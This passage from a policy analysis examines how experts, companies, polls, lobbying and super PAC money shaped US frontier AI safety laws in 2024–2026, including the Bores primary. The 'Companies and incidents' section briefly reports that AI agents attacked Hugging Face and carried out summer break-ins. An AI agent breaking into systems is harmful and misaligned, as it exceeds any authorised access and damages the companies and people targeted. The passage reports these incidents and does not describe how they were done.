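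The campaign for the RAISE Act succeeded in the legislature. Most Republicans and nearly every Democrat voted for the bill, according to Bores. Hochul then replaced most of its text with California's, so the working group probably influenced New York's final law more than the New York campaigners did.

Hochul had wanted to use only California's text, so the campaign can take some credit for the parts of New York's law that go beyond it, mainly the 72-hour deadline and the new rule-making office. It can also take credit for giving Hochul a bill to rewrite, since she might not have proposed one herself.

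### SB 813 and the problem of counting successes

Counting only the laws that passed would overstate the experts' success. In April 2025, 21 academics and policy specialists, including all four who wrote the SB 1047 letter, signed a letter supporting California's SB 813. Fathom (2025), the nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI safety, published the letter.

Under SB 813, the Attorney General would have accredited private bodies to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Participation would have been voluntary, and developers that took part would have received certain legal protections. By the end of that year's session, California had enacted SB 53 but not SB 813.

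Endorsements from eminent scientists were not enough to get a bill passed. SB 53 had the support of the governor's working group, while SB 813, which failed, asked legislators to give companies legal protection in return for joining a voluntary scheme. The idea behind SB 813 returned in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. A count that stopped in 2025 would therefore have missed some of the experts' influence.

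The letter also shows how little legislators can learn about a bill's design from an endorsement. Within nine months, the same four professors had backed a mandatory law that barred unsafe releases and a voluntary scheme that rewarded companies for joining. They could consistently support both, because either might be better than no law, but legislators could not tell from their signatures which one would work better.

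### Companies and incidents

Company support explains the outcomes in California better than expert support does. Prominent experts backed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so their backing cannot explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. SB 53 mostly required what leading developers already did, and Anthropic endorsed it.

Incidents explain some of what happened in 2026, but nothing before that year. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked the company. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate cited the incidents as a reason for binding standards. Bengio and others had warned of such behaviour years before, which may be why legislators already had bills to amend when the break-ins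 happened.

### What the polls asked

Public opinion is another possible explanation, but the polls on SB 1047 mostly show how much wording matters. The Center for AI Safety, whose action fund sponsored the bill, commissioned a David Binder Research poll in which 77 percent of Californians favoured requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. After the veto, the sponsors said that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill.

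The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned a poll that found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The question first stated that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. But the bill's cost threshold exempted nearly every start-up. The sponsors' question was fairer but mentioned no costs, and people who support testing in general may not support a particular bill.

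News organisations and polling firms have less at stake in these bills, but they have mostly asked about AI in general. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance but had risen faster than any other issue. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported both results.

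Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Opponents mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons, so the result is weak evidence of support for catastrophic risk laws.

Together, the polls suggest broad but shallow support for regulation. Politicians can therefore sign or veto a particular bill without much risk at the next election. This pattern of support may also explain why even the industry's main political fund says it supports AI regulation.

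### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

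The younger companies still spend less on lobbying than the older ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times).

These totals are a poor measure of pressure on safety bills. Companies do not have to report how much they spend on each subject, and they also lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts. Some of the money pays for lobbying in favour of regulation. Federal reports also leave out lobbying of the California, New York and Illinois legislatures, which passed the only frontier safety laws in the country.

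### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

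The first target of Leading the Future, a $100 million fund, was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The attack initially helped him by bringing him attention when he was not close to the front of a crowded field (Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Leading the Future told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Bores warned that its spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

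Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, came to Bores's defence. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its own money could not go to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The condition may matter little, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns. In one quarter, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

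Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg puts the total from all groups supporting Bores at $19 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote.

The result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted the RAISE Act. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI rules. He had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor. Adverts paid for by AI companies and investors often don't mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that their adverts in the Illinois primaries in March mostly promised opposition to Trump and support for liberal policies.

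Adam Kovacevich, founder of the industry group Chamber of Progress, thinks the money is partly meant to warn other politicians what happens if they regulate AI without the industry. If so, it didn't stop all of them. Pritzker signed Illinois's law 13 days after Bores lost, and six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act later that month. The money may still have deterred other legislators, but nobody can count the bills they decided not to write.

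The money may have mattered more in December 2025, when Hochul rewrote Bores's bill only weeks after Leading the Future had named him as its target. That timing fits the sponsors' complaint about rich opponents, but it does not show that she acted because of them.

### How the candidates fared

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. The table shows some of the contests they hoped to influence. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

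| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
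| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Both networks can still quote high success rates because they also backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this pattern in the record of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that other industries have copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to Sledge, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. Backing a certain winner may earn a donor the legislator's gratitude, but it doesn't change who holds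 the seat.

By late June, groups that favoured stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, against $22 million by groups that favoured lighter ones (Rogelberg). That does not fit the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation and accountability. But Leading the Future and its allies had raised far more, and could have outspent the groups that favoured stronger rules. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

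### Who pays the experts

Critics of the safety groups say a few rich donors pay for much of the movement, so its organisations are less independent than they look. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars and helped fund LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which might gain from laws that burden its rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

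Safety groups accused of working for Anthropic can reply that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, and that they often oppose the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, for example, was among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill in 2026. This is a good reply, but it is weaker against the charge that the groups all think alike. A donor that can choose which groups grow does not have to tell anyone what to say. A legislator who receives ten letters from groups with the same donor should count them as fewer than ten independent opinions.

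Some conflicts of interest are easier to remove. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 pointed out that the company might have profited from the bill, and he gave up his shares.

Safety advocates make the same kind of charge against their opponents, often with more direct evidence. Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including Li's. LeCun worked for Meta while campaigning against SB 1047. Opponents can answer that people who build and finance AI know best what a rule would cost, and that their pay does not explain their opinions. LeCun kept his opinions after he left Meta, although he now runs his own AI company.

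An advocate's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. A company's estimate of its own compliance costs and a safety group's account of a confidential test both deserve particular suspicion, because outsiders cannot see the company's accounts or the details of the test.

### Moving between roles

Singer and colleagues list where the 18 contributors to their November 2026 report on California's law now work. Five have moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins to Coefficient Giving. Michael Chen joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

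A sceptic could say that people who hope for a job at a company will go easy on it when they advise the state. The list shows that each of the five finished the work before moving, but not when any of them began talking to the new employer. The innocent explanation is that few people understand both frontier models and law, so companies, donors and agencies all try to hire the same ones. Chen's move may even help California, because an agency that has to sort incident reports needs somebody who has thought about how to sort them.

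Singer and colleagues helped readers by publishing the job moves. A state could go further and require advisers to disclose job talks while they are still writing. This would have almost no downside, whereas a long ban on joining a company afterwards would lead some of the best-qualified people to refuse to advise.

### What persuades legislators

In an experiment on AI policy itself, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and a control group's emails just described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, which the researchers considered equally effective. But they measured engagement by clicks on links and interest in a webinar,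 which don't show whether an office would support a bill.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) came closer to measuring support for real bills. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills to help veterans. A nonpartisan legislative staff member gave other legislators the same information. The staff member's briefings raised the share who co-sponsored a bill by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between the bills. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he knew many of the legislators and met almost all of those assigned to him. In three more experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information by email or post, which did not win their public support either.

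The bills in these experiments were much less contentious than SB 1047, and only one staff member took part. The campaigner and the lobbyists started after others had drafted the bills, so the experiments cannot measure the influence of experts who help draft a bill. Even so, the results fit what happened in California, where a group that endorsed no bill seems to have changed the law more than a letter from more famous scientists did.

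Researchers can also contribute to a legislature's routine work. Penn State describes a trial that connected researchers with congressional offices. The participating offices sponsored over 20 percent more bills containing research language than the control group did, though such language doesn't guarantee that a bill is good. Their members did not become more likely to choose studies that suited them.

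Expert advice probably works best before a subject becomes a political fight. Legislators interviewed for an article by SPSP, a society of psychologists, said research was easier to use on technical questions that no large campaign donor cared about. Frontier AI was close to being such a question in 2023, but it no longer is after more than $20 million of spending on one primary.

Legislators also learn from colleagues. Rutgers (2024) describes earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training often act as trusted sources for other legislators. Bores, a former computer engineer, may have helped the RAISE Act by acting as such a source as well as by writing the bill.

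### Informing and campaigning

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an "honest broker", who sets out the available choices and what is known about each, from an "issue advocate", who argues for one of them. The working group acted more like an honest broker, and the experts who wrote the SB 1047 letter acted more like issue advocates. Neither role is dishonest, and someone who thinks a bill could prevent a catastrophe has good reason to campaign for it.

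A campaigner has a reason to leave things out. A letter urging a governor to sign a bill is unlikely to include the best argument for a veto, which a good briefing must include. This becomes a problem when experts campaign in the language of a briefing, for example by presenting a preference about open-weight models as a scientific finding. Bengio avoided this in his reply to Li when he wrote that a democratic process should decide which risks were acceptable.

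A briefing can also be slanted without anyone lying, because whoever chooses the policy options can leave out a ban or doing nothing. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American AI policy, found that experts still largely drove the agenda and that the public had little part in shaping solutions. Legislators therefore need to ask who chose the options as well as whether the facts are right.

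### When eminent experts disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 and LeCun opposed it. A legislator therefore could not have settled the matter by comparing the experts' eminence, and counting signatures would mostly have measured which side was better organised.

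Breaking the disagreement into smaller questions helps, because many of them can be answered without a famous scientist. A legislature's own lawyers could have settled Li and Bengio's dispute about the shutdown duty by reading the bill. Experiments can test whether a model helps beginners make a virus. How much open research to give up for a small reduction in risk is partly a question of values, which voters elect legislators to decide.

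Forecasts are harder to judge. A legislator can ask each expert for a probability and a date, the reasons behind them, how the expert's earlier forecasts turned out, and what result would change the expert's mind. An expert who can't name such a result, however distinguished, is a less useful adviser.

A legislator doesn't have to decide which expert is right. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 percent, and another thinks it is practically zero. A legislator who gives the first expert a one-in-five chance of being right should put the chance of disaster at about 0.2 percent, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. A rule that costs $10 million and cuts the risk by a tenth would be worth having, because it would save $20 million on average. A rule that costs $260 million because it delays a release would cost more than it saves, even if it removed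 the risk completely.

That answer would change if the disaster were larger or if the legislator had more confidence in the worried expert. Nonpartisan staff could repeat the calculation with several sets of numbers and show both experts the results before the vote. If the experts still disagree, the legislator will at least know which number they disagree about.
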